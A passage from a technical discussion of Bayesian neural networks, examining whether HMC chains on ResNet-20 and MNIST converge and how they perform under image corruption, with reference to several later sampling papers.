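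Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, repeated the check on corrupted images, using the same released samples. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the clean test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To test how much of the disagreement came from having only 240 samples per chain, they built artificial chains by drawing samples at random, with replacement, from the first chain. These agreed on more than 94% of the images under every corruption. The real chains also differed in accuracy by up to 8 points on some corruptions. They conclude that no chain explored the whole posterior, and that more chains would probably find new regions. Their resampling treats the samples in a chain as independent, so the artificial chains agree too well if successive samples resemble each other. This is unlikely to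 explain a gap of more than 30 points.

The HMC results therefore do not establish how the exact posterior of a ResNet-20 behaves on corrupted images. An average over many more regions might be more accurate, just as an ensemble is more accurate than its members.

The argument about undetermined weights follows from Bayes' theorem, so it does not depend on the chains. The sampler should also work best in these directions, since Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues chose the path length to give independent samples from a Gaussian as wide as the prior. Differences between chains are also too small to explain the main result, because HMC's average corrupted accuracy varied by only about 1 point between chains and the ensemble was 6 points ahead.

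In the MNIST experiments with a fully connected network, increasing the number of HMC samples from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy only from 90.7% to 91.3% under impulse noise and from 22.3% to 23.4% on brightened digits. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) tests a different algorithm, a learned sampler whose predictions are similar to HMC's on clean CIFAR-10 images. The sampler was competitive under mild corruption, but under strong corruption it had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared. Deep ensembles did better than it at every corruption strength.

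Convergence has remained hard to establish in later work. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) ran four chains on a medium-sized regression network. The chains of one sampler agreed but moved so slowly that the paper does not claim full convergence. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports reasonable mixing in the outputs and weaker mixing in the weights, probably in part because symmetries give a network many equivalent weight settings. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) gives up guaranteed convergence for speed and starts its chains from the members of a deep ensemble.

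*Connecting the Dots* (2024) argues that a good test of convergence should not penalise chains for disagreeing, because sampling is useful because it visits different peaks of the posterior. That is a reasonable defence of sampling as a way to make predictions, but chains that each cover a different part of the posterior still cannot show what the full posterior would predict.

Sharma and colleagues also varied how many weights HMC sampled, on small regression problems where the test inputs came from a gap in the training data. They sampled the weights with the largest trained values first and kept the others fixed, so the last weights they added were those that ordinary training had left near zero. Predictions improved as they sampled more weights, and then got worse.
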